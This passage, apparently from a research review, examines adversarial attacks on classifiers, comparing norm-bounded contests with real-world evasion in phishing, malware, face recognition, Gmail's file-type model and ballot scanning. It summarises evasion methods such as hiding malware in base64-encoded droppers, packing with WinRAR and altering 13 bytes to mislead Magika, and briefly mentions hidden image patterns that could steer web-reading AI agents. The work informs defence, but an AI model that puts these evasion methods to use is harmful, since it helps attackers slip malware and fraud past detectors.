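| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | not tested | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Training on the plain artificial attack achieved 58% of the available gain for SL2013 and 71% for Hidost. For the numerical version of PDFRate, it worked slightly better than training on EvadeML. All the detectors were the same type of model and faced the same attack, so the features they used made a large difference.

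The results in the fourth column come from adding a little knowledge about malware. Tong and colleagues looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without disabling the malicious code. SL2013 had 8 among its 6,087 features, including one that records whether a script runs when someone opens the file. Training on the artificial attack worked much better when the attack had to leave these features unchanged. But the choice of features could matter, since fixing only those related to JavaScript raised SL2013 to 100% but left Hidost at 53%.

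Detectors trained on EvadeML, a realistic attack, could still fail badly against other attacks. Most of them detected none of the examples from MalGAN, which disguises malware by adding features found in harmless files. Detectors trained on the artificial attack with conserved features detected all of the MalGAN examples. Another attack hid telltale keywords by writing them in a numerical code. The numerical version of PDFRate caught 30% of these files after training on EvadeML and 100% after training on the plain artificial attack.

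This is good evidence for abstract threat models. A realistic attack represents only one way of evading a detector, and a model can overfit to it just as it can to a norm. The artificial attack covered more possibilities because it wasn't tied to any one technique. Training on it did make the detector perform worse on ordinary files, especially when false alarms had to be very rare, but holding the conserved features fixed removed much of that loss.

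### Glasses and stickers

Two of the researchers who worked on PDF files then asked the same question about images. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested norm-bounded defences against two well-known attacks on physical objects. In one, the attacker prints an adversarial pattern on glasses frames to fool face recognition, and in the other, the attacker puts stickers on a stop sign. The paper simulated both by altering digital images, which spared the attacker problems such as changing camera angles and imperfect printing, so a real attacker would probably do somewhat worse.

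The face recogniser distinguished ten people and was 98.94% accurate on clean photographs. The attack's frames covered 6.5% of the pixels. The best adversarially trained model, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, was less than 70% accurate on clean photographs and less than 40% accurate against strong versions of the attack. Randomised smoothing, which averages answers over noisy copies of the image, was less than 20% accurate against fairly weak versions and often close to zero against strong ones.

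On stop signs, most adversarially trained models were no more than slightly better than the ordinary one, and the best of them fell below 50% accuracy against strong attacks. Randomised smoothing reached a little over 60%. The test set had only 40 stop signs, so each one accounted for 2.5 percentage points, but the shortfall is too large for a few signs to explain.

These defences did work against the attacks they were built for. Under a 20-step L-infinity attack at 8/255, one adversarially trained face recogniser kept 73.62% accuracy while the ordinary one fell to zero. Wu and colleagues concluded that the training had succeeded but that the threat model matched the physical attacks poorly. A sticker changes a small area much more strongly than an L-infinity attack, which alters the whole picture slightly.

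They then trained models on a different artificial attack, which places a rectangle anywhere in the picture and fills it with an adversarial pattern. To save time, the attack first tests a plain grey rectangle in different places and keeps the most damaging position, then runs PGD on the pixels inside. For the 32-by-32 pictures of signs, the rectangle covered about 5% of each picture.

Models trained this way were over 90% accurate against the stickers and still recognised every clean stop sign. Training on rectangles also worked much better than the norm-bounded defences against the glasses frames, although the frames aren't rectangular. It protected face recognition against adversarial patches too, even when a patch covered 20% of the picture.

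Both sides can use this result. The rectangle attack is artificial and has exact rules, as defenders of the contests recommend, and the training method is the one Mądry and colleagues used. But the protection came from choosing a threat model that resembles what someone with a sticker can do. The training method carried over well, as Mangal and colleagues argue such methods can, but the models trained against norm-bounded perturbations offered little protection.

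### Attacks kept out of training

An attacker may also use a method that nobody anticipated. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs and tested them on six attacks kept out of training, including ones that warped the picture, covered it with fog or snow, or altered how a JPEG file stores it. One of the six still used a norm, L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

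Each model was scored against each attack at six strengths. A score of 100 means the model did as well as the best models trained specifically against that attack.

| L-infinity budget in training | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity | Average score against unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
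| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on small perturbations tripled the score against unseen attacks. But as the training budget rose past about 8/255, models became worse at resisting unseen attacks while their L-infinity score kept rising. An L-infinity leaderboard would rank the model trained at 16/255 above the one trained at 4/255, even though the 4/255 model resists unseen attacks better.

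The choice of norm also mattered. The best L2-trained model scored 50.7 against unseen attacks. Training on L2 and L-infinity together took twice the computation and raised the score only to 50.9.

In a 2023 version of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues added many more attacks, including some that overlay wood grain or coloured polygons. The attacker controls a set of hidden values δ, which determine details such as the brightness of each snowflake:

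x_adv = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A is the program that draws the effect on picture x. A norm limit still applies, but to the settings of the effect, so the picture itself can change by a large distance.

An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, had an average accuracy of 1.6% against the eight main attacks. L-infinity training raised this to 10.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 54.5%. L2 training raised it to 13.9% and lowered clean accuracy to 56.1%. A newer network, ConvNeXt-base, scored 22.3% against the attacks after L-infinity training, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary network of similar size and design.

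Some models did fairly well without any norm-bounded training. A large ConvNeXt-V2 model trained on extra data had a robust accuracy of zero against L-infinity attacks but 19.2% against the eight unseen ones, almost twice the score of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues take such cases as evidence that Lp robustness isn't necessary for resisting other attacks. These cases only slightly weaken the defenders' prediction that a model that fails against small perturbations will fail against everything else, because the large model still misclassified about four in five attacked images.

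Norm-bounded training also worked better when combined with PixMix, which trains a network on pictures blended with complex patterns. On CIFAR-10, PixMix alone scored 15.0%, L-infinity training at 8/255 alone scored 41.4%, and the two together scored 47.4%. The combination also had higher clean accuracy than L-infinity training alone.

These experiments measure how broad a model's robustness is, but their attacks aren't necessarily realistic. For example, nobody can choose the brightness of individual snowflakes in front of a camera. The experiments' main lesson for the contests is that a model's norm-bounded score and its broader robustness score often rise together but can also move in opposite directions.

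### By-products of adversarial training

Norm-bounded training might be valuable even where it doesn't stop an attacker. Mangal and colleagues list several claimed benefits, including better transfer learning (reusing a trained network as the starting point for a new task), greater robustness to unfamiliar kinds of data, and predictions that are easier to interpret. They cite other studies for these claims, including Salman and colleagues' 2020 work on transfer learning, and give no measurements of their own. Such benefits would support the view that the contests are basic research.

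The evidence on natural damage such as blur and bad weather is mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues found that models that did well on ImageNet-C, a standard test of pictures damaged without an attacker, also tended to resist random versions of the new attacks. When an attacker optimised the effects, the results looked more like those for norm-bounded attacks. Robustness to ordinary snow therefore seems partly separate from robustness to snow optimised by an attacker. Kang and colleagues found that L2 training substantially improved robustness to every unseen attack except fog.

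Other methods can provide some of the same protection with less loss of clean accuracy. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of altered pictures, raised a ResNet-50's score against unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. L2 training raised the score much more, but the model with the best score lost about ten points of clean accuracy.

Adversarial training may also be useful in neuroscience. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that models of brain activity built on adversarially trained networks respond to small, targeted changes in a more brain-like way than models built on ordinary networks.

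Adversarial training can also help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models transfer to other models better than those made on ordinary models. The neuroscience study similarly found that examples transferred reliably from robust networks but weakly among standard ones. This is probably because, to fool a robust network, an attack has to alter features that other networks also use.

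An attacker without access to a target model's internals could therefore download a defended model and use it to prepare the attack. RobustBench's public library makes such models easy to find. Awad and colleagues recommend that robustness tests also measure how well adversarial examples made on a model transfer to others. This would count against a defence that protects its own model but makes other models easier to attack.

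### When the substitute works

Norm-bounded training is most likely to help when a realistic attack changes the same features as the artificial one, in roughly the same direction. The botnet detectors met this condition. Knowing what an attacker can't change also helps, as the PDF experiments showed, because developers can then train the model on more plausible attacks without tying it to a single technique.

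Robustness to small perturbations tends not to protect against attackers who make larger changes than the perturbation budget allows, such as rewriting a program or putting a sticker on a sign. For example, a defended digit classifier failed when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background. Raising the budget isn't a reliable remedy, since Kang and colleagues found that larger budgets eventually reduced robustness to other attacks.

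A defender can't tell from robust accuracy at 8/255 which situation they are in. Finding out requires some realistic examples, but perhaps not many. Tong and colleagues used only 40 malicious files to generate the EvadeML examples for retraining, and Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that if artificial examples don't help in a small trial, generating more won't help either. A team that can obtain a few dozen realistic attacks can therefore check whether norm-bounded training works for its own system before accepting lower clean accuracy.

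## What real attackers do

Critics call the norm-bounded threat model unrealistic, and researchers can check that claim against what spammers, fraudsters and malware writers have done. The evidence mostly supports the critics, because nearly all documented evasion is crude. But the evidence is thin, and in some settings an attacker does need a change that people won't notice.

Much of the evidence about real attackers concerns whether they use gradients, not how much they change the input. Square Attack stays within a perturbation budget without using gradients, while a fraudster could use gradients to design a web page that looks nothing like the original. Evidence that attackers don't compute gradients therefore doesn't show that their changes are large, although in practice they often are.

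### Phishing pages

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of how real attackers behave. Its six authors came from two universities and three companies, including Meta. The idea followed a 2022 seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples.

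*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* analyzes data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords and other details. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 samples, and experts had to review them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. The paper comes with screenshots of 100 such pages.

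These samples were a good place to look for attacks that make the smallest change needed to fool a model. Such a change leaves the input just past the point where the model's answer flips, so the model should be unsure about it. A stronger attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so nobody would have sent the page for review.

In a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected about 451,000 real phishing pages and tested detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of well-known brands. They reviewed 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For three of the four detectors that worked by recognising logos, visible differences explained between 55.5% and 76% of the misses. Some pages had no logo, some had one in a different colour,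 and one imitation of Facebook's login page spelled the name in capitals.

Not all of these differences were deliberate. Between 10% and 19% of the three detectors' misses involved an outdated logo, perhaps only because the phisher had copied an old page. Phishers also had little need for more sophisticated methods. The same detectors caught only 49% to 61% of a varied sample of 4,190 phishing pages, partly because the sample included brands they did not cover.

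In this evidence, the remaining misses come closest to showing real attackers using small perturbations. Phishpedia, one of the detectors, treats two logos as a match if their similarity score is at least 0.83. Ji and colleagues examined 206 logos that looked like the real ones but that Phishpedia missed, and 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. They suggest that some phishers may be adjusting logos to stay below the threshold. However, any logo the detector misses scores below the threshold, and a poor copy could easily fall just short of it by accident.

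Other phishers prevent the classifier from receiving the page that the victim sees, which makes its robust accuracy irrelevant. Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026) describes a tool for exposing phishing campaigns that hide their content to evade detection. The tool looks for evidence about a whole campaign instead of labeling pages one at a time.

### The system around the model

The model is only one part of the system an attacker has to defeat. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The early layers block bulk attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The detector's response is delayed and draws on several layers, so a spammer may not know which one caught a message, or even that a machine learning model was involved.

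Academic research seldom includes the surroundings in which real attacks take place. A review of 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of those 88, 78 dealt solely with deep learning, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

The labour an attack takes can matter more than the number of queries, the usual measure of its efficiency. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team used 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the attack that used the fewest queries may have taken a lot of time.

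Computing an adversarial example may be easy. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the view that the hard part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature. If so, criminals may avoid these attacks because of the engineering required, and could start using them if ready-made tools became available.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack requires. The share reporting that outsiders had access to the inputs, with or without access to the model, was 34.6%.

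The survey also included a question about how many queries an outsider could submit. The table compares the answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
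| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

Researchers have concentrated on the range of query limits that practitioners reported least often, apart from the very highest range. This mismatch is less serious than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with no limit. About 24% of practitioners reported a limit of at least 1,000 queries, or no limit. The Adversarial Vision Challenge, which allowed up to 1,000 queries per picture, was therefore plausible for a minority of systems. Another 7.4% of practitioners said outsiders could submit inputs but had no access to the outputs, the model or the training data, which is close to the position of attackers at NIPS 2017.

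Practitioners could report only the access they knew about, and attackers may find other routes. Of those surveyed, 48.1% also adapted models from third parties. If such a model is public, adversarial examples made on it may also work on systems adapted from it, so 4.1% probably understates how many systems a gradient-based attack could reach.

### Incidents and costs

Lists of real-world attacks on AI contain few cases of criminals using adversarial examples. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined eight supposedly real cases, most of them from a catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Several were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the affected company. In the clearest case of criminal gain, attackers took $77 million in a fraud against a Chinese government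 tax system. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face recognition check, and did not need to make barely visible changes to a picture.

Robust machine learning would have helped in one of the other cases. A malicious file could fool an antivirus product if it also contained text that the product associated with harmless software. Home users could buy the product, so anyone could take it apart and study the model inside. Raff and colleagues considered a more robust model one of the few workable remedies, although the attack resembled an old trick against spam filters more than a contest entry.

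*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) also reports a "striking absence of documented cases" of malicious gradient-based attacks on systems in use. By then, the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues had more than 18,000 citations. People who try to fool cameras usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

The situation is similar for systems that detect intruders on a computer network. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that researchers often overlook how these systems change over time, which can make an attack obsolete. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't see the model's gradients and that these systems aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. It considers the most practical attacks to be simple changes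 made without any knowledge of the model.

For many companies, a robust model would therefore cost more than it saved. Raff and colleagues make a calculation like Goodfellow's, for a robust model that makes no more errors on attacked inputs than on clean ones. If every error costs the same and training costs nothing extra, it is worth using only when

z < A × p

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is again the share of inputs that are attacks and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the loss has to stay below 0.95 percentage points. Bunzel's average loss for defended CIFAR-10 models was 7.59 points, which at the same accuracy would be worthwhile only if about 8% of inputs were attacks. Even that is generous to the defence, since real defences often fail. The threshold falls if a successful attack costs far more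 than an ordinary mistake, as it might for a bank that lends money to a fraudster.

### When people must not notice

An attacker has reason to keep changes small when a person and a machine look at the same thing and only the machine needs to get it wrong. Phishing can work this way, because the page still has to convince its victim. *VisualPhishNet* (2019) assumes that phishers will avoid changes that would make a page look badly designed or unlike the site it imitates. Phishers also control the image files on their pages, so they can set exact pixel values. But the capitalised Facebook logo suggests that victims tolerate much larger changes than a contest would allow.

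Advertisers have a stronger reason to keep changes small. Some ad blockers recognise adverts by their appearance, and in 2019 Florian Tramèr and other researchers studied how publishers might get past them. The advertiser wants people to see the advert as designed, so a conspicuous change defeats the purpose. The blocker also runs on the user's computer, so advertisers and publishers can get a copy to study. In this case, the white-box attacker assumed in the contests fairly describes someone with an ordinary commercial motive.

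Artists may want the same kind of change to protect their work. Tools such as Glaze alter a picture slightly before an artist posts it, to try to stop image generators from learning the artist's style. The change has to be small because the artist still wants the picture to look good. The target is a model that trains on the picture, so robust accuracy on a classification leaderboard doesn't measure how well the protection works.

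Attackers could also target AI agents that read web pages and act for their users. A photograph might look ordinary to the user but contain a hidden pattern that the agent responds to, much as prompt injection hides instructions in text. The website may resize or compress the picture after the attacker uploads it, which changes the pixels the attacker chose. The attacker has a reason to keep the perturbation small only if a person might look at the page.

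The attacker has no natural reason to stop at 8/255 in any of these settings. The real limit is whether people notice or mind the change, which depends on the picture and how carefully they look. The norm is still a reasonable stand-in for that limit here, but not when the attacker can knock over a stop sign instead of altering it subtly.

### Gmail's malware scanner

Attackers usually have an easier option than computing gradients, but *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception in Gmail. Scanning every attachment with every malware detector would be too slow, so Gmail first identifies each attachment's file type and then sends it to a suitable scanner. One of the programs it used for this was Magika, a neural network that Google had also released to the public with the same parameters. Outsiders therefore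 had white-box access to part of Gmail's malware detection system.

The researchers used gradients to choose small changes that made Magika misidentify a file's type, which could send malware to the wrong scanner. They altered only parts of a file that could change without breaking it. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file types. With the Gmail team's permission, they then sent a malicious file to their own account, and it arrived. The file also had to get past Gmail's other checks, and the method used to do this might make some recipients less likely to open it.

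Disguising malware from a specialised scanner normally takes a lot of work. Researchers instead misled the program that chose the scanner, which was easier and made a method from the academic literature the practical choice. They reported no sign that criminals had used this attack.

The number of changed bytes is an L0 measure. Nasr and colleagues used it to show how fragile the model was and to compare defences. They didn't use it to limit the attacker, because malware doesn't have to resemble the original file.

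Adversarial training was a poor defense. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, a loss that would affect a great many users of an email service. Training against changes of up to 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Attacks larger than those used in training still succeeded almost every time.

Nasr and colleagues instead used a secret key to scramble the input lightly before the production model read it, so that an attacker who practised on the public version would learn little about the one in Gmail. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes then succeeded only 20% of the time, and Google deployed the defence. An attacker who obtained the key could still break it, so it would score poorly on a white-box leaderboard. The researchers wanted to keep Magika from being the weakest part of the system, which is a more modest goal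 than making the model robust.

### Marks on a ballot

An attacker who tampers with ballots before an election has to make them look normal to voters. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who compromises a ballot printer and adds faint marks to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name. If the voter leaves that race blank, a machine may count a vote for that candidate. If the voter chooses someone else, the machine may detect two votes and reject the voter's choice. The researchers tested models they had trained themselves, none of which are used in US elections.

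White-box access is plausible here because US voting standards forbid manufacturers from keeping their specifications proprietary. The limit on visibility is also realistic. Kamal and colleagues had six US election security experts look at printed examples and decide by majority vote which levels of change were imperceptible. For L-infinity, the experts chose 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

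The team printed and scanned 144,000 attacked bubbles, covering four models, six attacks and six perturbation sizes. The table shows each model's lowest accuracy across the six attacks at the perturbation sizes the experts had approved.

| Model | Attacked image file | Printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|
| SVM (a simple linear model) | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 97.1% |
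| CaiT | 49.8% | 50.1% |

Printing the images reversed the models' robustness ranking. The two models that failed completely on image files were the most robust on printed images, so a leaderboard based on files would have put the wrong models at the top. L2 and L-infinity attacks were the most effective on files, but L1 attacks, which limit the total change to an image, were the most effective on printed images against three of the four models.

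A score near 50% can mean complete success for an attacker who wants blank bubbles counted as votes. Half the bubbles were blank and half were filled, and the models often misread all the blank ones while reading the filled ones correctly. Scores on the scanned bubbles could fall further, because the researchers cleaned up the images before classifying them and an attacker might design marks that survive the cleanup.

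Changing an election's result would still be a large undertaking. By the study's formula, in a big election that would otherwise finish 50% to 48%, about 4% of all ballots would need marks just to produce a tie, even if every mark fooled the machine. A hand count could also recover the true result, because people would read the bubbles correctly. The constraints on the attack are realistic, but the scenario depends on election officials adopting such a model and not checking its results.

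### Why a lack of known attacks is weak evidence

Attackers use the easiest method that works, so what they do now partly reflects how weak current defences are. A phisher who can get past a detector by removing a logo has no reason to compute gradients. Raff and colleagues expect this to change if companies improve their ordinary security but leave their models as they are, because adversarial attacks would eventually become the easiest way in. They recommend that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others prepare first, because they attract the attackers with the most to gain or the most resources.

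Successful attacks are also hard to detect. A fooled detector raises no alert, and an incident database contains only what someone noticed and made public. Even when investigators find a malicious file that got through, they may not be able to tell whether its author used gradients or trial and error, or just got lucky. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about detecting attacks, but the answers clustered so evenly around the middle of the scale that the researchers couldn't use them.

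Sample size also matters. If 3% of the phishing pages that the commercial detector had trouble with were gradient-based attacks, an expert who could recognise every one would still find none in about one in 20 random samples of 100 pages. There is therefore fairly good evidence that such attacks are not common in phishing, but little evidence about rare attacks on valuable targets.

Despite the title of their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for forensic methods that could recognise an adversarial example after the event. Until investigators have such methods, a company can learn more from testing its own system, as Google did with Gmail, than from the absence of reported attacks.

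## Image and malware contests without a norm bound

Since 2018, several groups have organised contests with no distance limit, much as critics of the norm-bounded contests had asked. Two covered image classifiers and relied on people to judge the attacks. A yearly series on malware detectors instead required every altered program to keep working.

### Bird or bicycle

Google Brain announced the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge in September 2018, two months after Gilmer and colleagues published their criticism. Carlini and Goodfellow were among the organisers. The task, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), was to decide whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle, which people find very easy. A defence could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain.

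*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) described a contest in which attackers would get each defence's code and parameters. They could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, and it would not have to stay close to an original image. The paper suggested taking new photographs, using 3D rendering software or running an image generator. A single confident error would break a defence. A defence could abstain on any attack, so to rule out one that abstained on everything, the organisers required each defence to answer on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures and get every answer right.

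At least three people would judge each attack, and it would count only if all of them were certain that it showed a bird and no bicycle, or a bicycle and no bird. The bird or bicycle also had to fill at least half the picture, be completely visible and look real. These conditions made the labels trustworthy but excluded some realistic attacks, such as a picture of a bicycle half hidden behind a hedge.

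Half the prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days after the organisers put a small bounty on it, and the other half to attackers. The organisers hadn't yet decided the total.

Brown and colleagues calculated that fewer than one in 10^4,494 of all possible ImageNet-sized pictures lie within 16/255 of a test picture, so norm-bounded contests leave almost all possible pictures untested. But nearly all of these are random noise, which the judges would have rejected, so the figure matters less than it seems to.

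Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two were norm-bounded: SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and the Boundary attack, which needs only the model's decisions. The third searched a grid of rotations and shifts. Brown and colleagues knew the warm-up was a poor test. They stopped both norm-bounded attacks with a worthless defence. It added a little random noise to each picture, which disrupted the Boundary attack, and rounded the model's confidence to 0 or 1, which left SPSA no gradient to estimate.

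The table gives accuracy on the bird-or-bicycle task when a model could abstain on a fifth of the pictures. The figures come from the challenge's project page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*.

| Defence | Date | Rotations and shifts | SPSA (L-infinity) | Boundary (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
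| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The January entry got at most ten of the attacked pictures wrong, but it took another eleven months for someone to submit a model with no errors. The project page still describes the organisers as verifying that result and preparing to launch the full contest. According to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a directory listing for the project, its code last changed in September 2020. The full contest therefore seems never to have opened. Only the warm-up produced results, and two of its three attacks were the kind the challenge was meant to move beyond.

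### Human raters at CVPR 2021

A contest at CVPR 2021, a leading computer-vision conference, did run to the end. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) argue that real attackers can make large, visible changes and that these are a greater threat than imperceptible ones. Contestants altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers they couldn't inspect, and nobody submitted defences.

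In the two preliminary rounds, a computer scored the entries:

score = 100 × S_success × S_FID × S_LPIPS

S_success is the share of pictures that fooled the classifiers. S_FID falls as the altered pictures, taken as a set, become statistically less like the originals. S_LPIPS compares the altered pictures with their originals, using a neural network's internal responses instead of raw pixel values:

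S_LPIPS = √(1 − 2 × (d − 0.2)), with d clipped to between 0.2 and 0.7

A distance d of up to 0.2 does not lower the score, 0.45 lowers it by about 29%, and 0.7 or more reduces it to zero. Chen and colleagues added this term because contestants could otherwise have submitted unrelated photographs from the internet. Although the contest had no norm bound, entries still had to stay close to a given original. This was sensible for the organisers' purposes, but it excluded all the attackers Gilmer and colleagues had described who choose their own starting point, such as spammers.

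In the final round, five human raters compared each successful attack with the original picture and voted on whether the meaning had changed. If they voted that it had, the attack earned nothing. Otherwise it earned up to one point, depending on their average rating of its image quality. There were 5,000 pictures, so the highest possible total was 5,000 points.

| Place | Team | Limit on the change | Machine score, second round | Final score from raters |
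|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AdvRandom | L-infinity, from 4/255 to 64/255 depending on the picture | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| 2 | GoodAdv | No norm; reweighted the picture's frequencies | 57.32 | 2,114 |
| 3 | DemiguiseWoo | Penalties for LPIPS and squared pixel distance | 63.31 | 1,861 |
| 4 | Advers | L-infinity, 32/255 | 66.27 | 1,816 |
| 5 | fangzheng00 | L-infinity, 16/255 | 56.37 | 1,805 |

Three of the top five teams, including the winner, adopted L-infinity limits that the rules didn't require. The Advers team had tried many kinds of attack in the first round and chose an L-infinity-limited one because it got a higher machine score. Three teams, again including the winner, used the momentum method that had won TSAIL the attack tracks at NIPS 2017.

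AdvRandom's main idea was to give each picture its own budget. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022) describe the method in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*. They divided their models into two groups and computed the attack on one, starting with a small budget and increasing it until the other group gave the correct label a probability below a set threshold (1% in the contest). The second group stood in for the unknown classifier, so each picture received roughly the smallest change likely to transfer.

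The scoring rewarded resemblance to the original, and small changes to pixel values are an efficient way to preserve it, so the choice of L-infinity doesn't show that norm-bounded attacks are the most dangerous kind. But the contest did allow much larger changes than its predecessors. Many of AdvRandom's changes must have been visible, since its largest budget was four times the largest at NIPS 2017 and its average quality score was 2.85 out of 5, where the middle grade meant a picture that looked "so so".

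GoodAdv ranked fourth of these five teams on the second-round machine score but second with the human raters. The rounds used different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the automatic measures couldn't have entirely replaced the raters.

### Malware that still had to run

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) began in 2019. Contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and had to get altered versions past three detectors. Each altered program earned one point for every detector it evaded, for a maximum score of 150. Contestants could change the programs as much as they wanted, but a sandbox ran every altered program to check that it still behaved like the original.

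Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* argues that malware evasion deserves attention because changing one byte can stop a program from working, whereas slightly changing one pixel leaves a picture recognisable. It also acknowledges that the contest was unrealistic in two ways. Real malware writers more often alter the source code, which contestants didn't have. The detectors were also too sensitive for commercial use, because the organisers had set them to catch all 50 malicious programs, and two of the detectors flagged more than half of harmless files.

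In 2019, contestants had full access to the detectors, but most of the successful methods were simple. According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, contestants added data to the end of the file, inserted sections copied from harmless programs, or compressed the whole file with a packer. William Fleshman was first to reach 150 points, and another contestant did so within hours.

In 2020 the organisers let contestants submit detectors too. Each detector had to flag fewer than 1% of harmless files, miss fewer than 10% of malicious ones and return a result within five seconds. These conditions stopped teams from gaining robustness by making a detector useless on ordinary files, a fault that Gilmer and colleagues had found in defence papers. Attackers could query the detectors but not inspect them.

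Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin led the winning attack team. They first repeated an approach from the previous year, adding random bytes and text from harmless programs, which earned only 44 points. *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) describes how they then hid each malicious program inside a dropper, a second program that releases it when run. This evaded the organisers' detector, which relied mainly on the file's header. To evade another detector, they added a list of functions that the dropper never used. The last one checked for suspicious text inside the file, so they encoded the hidden program in base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. They beat all three detectors on all 50 programs without using a gradient. One of the three was their own, so they knew more about it than attackers were supposed to.

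A team from the Technische Universität Braunschweig won the prize for the best defence. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes the team's detector as combining several kinds of classifier with a defence that tracked earlier submissions. It resisted a variety of attacks from independent contestants, but Ceschin and Botacin got all 50 programs past it. TSAIL's denoiser at NIPS 2017 also won despite doing very badly against its strongest opponent.

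The organisers also checked whether these tricks worked outside the contest. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports a test of ten of the original programs on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. On average, 79% of the products detected the originals, and 62% detected the winners' versions. Packing the same programs into self-extracting archives with WinRAR, an ordinary compression tool, lowered detection to 53%. Ten files are too few for a precise comparison, but anyone with WinRAR could have matched the winning entry against these products.

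### Phishing pages and faces

In 2021 the organisers added a phishing track, partly because web pages are easier to alter than programs. Apruzzese and colleagues later discussed this contest. According to Kaspersky's winning team, contestants had to get ten pages past seven detectors, and a screenshot of each altered page had to have the same hash (a short code computed from the image) as one of the original.

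The hash let the organisers check entries automatically and with little effort. Contestants could rewrite a page's code freely, but they couldn't use the visible tricks that Ji and colleagues found on real phishing pages, such as recolouring or removing a logo.

The 2022 contest kept the phishing track and replaced the malware tracks with face recognition. CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete in the Annual Machine Learning Security Evasion* (2022) offered points for fooling the model only if the altered face looked identical to the original. The organisers had a background in computer security, but they too went back to requiring imperceptible changes when they moved to photographs.

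### The cost of judging

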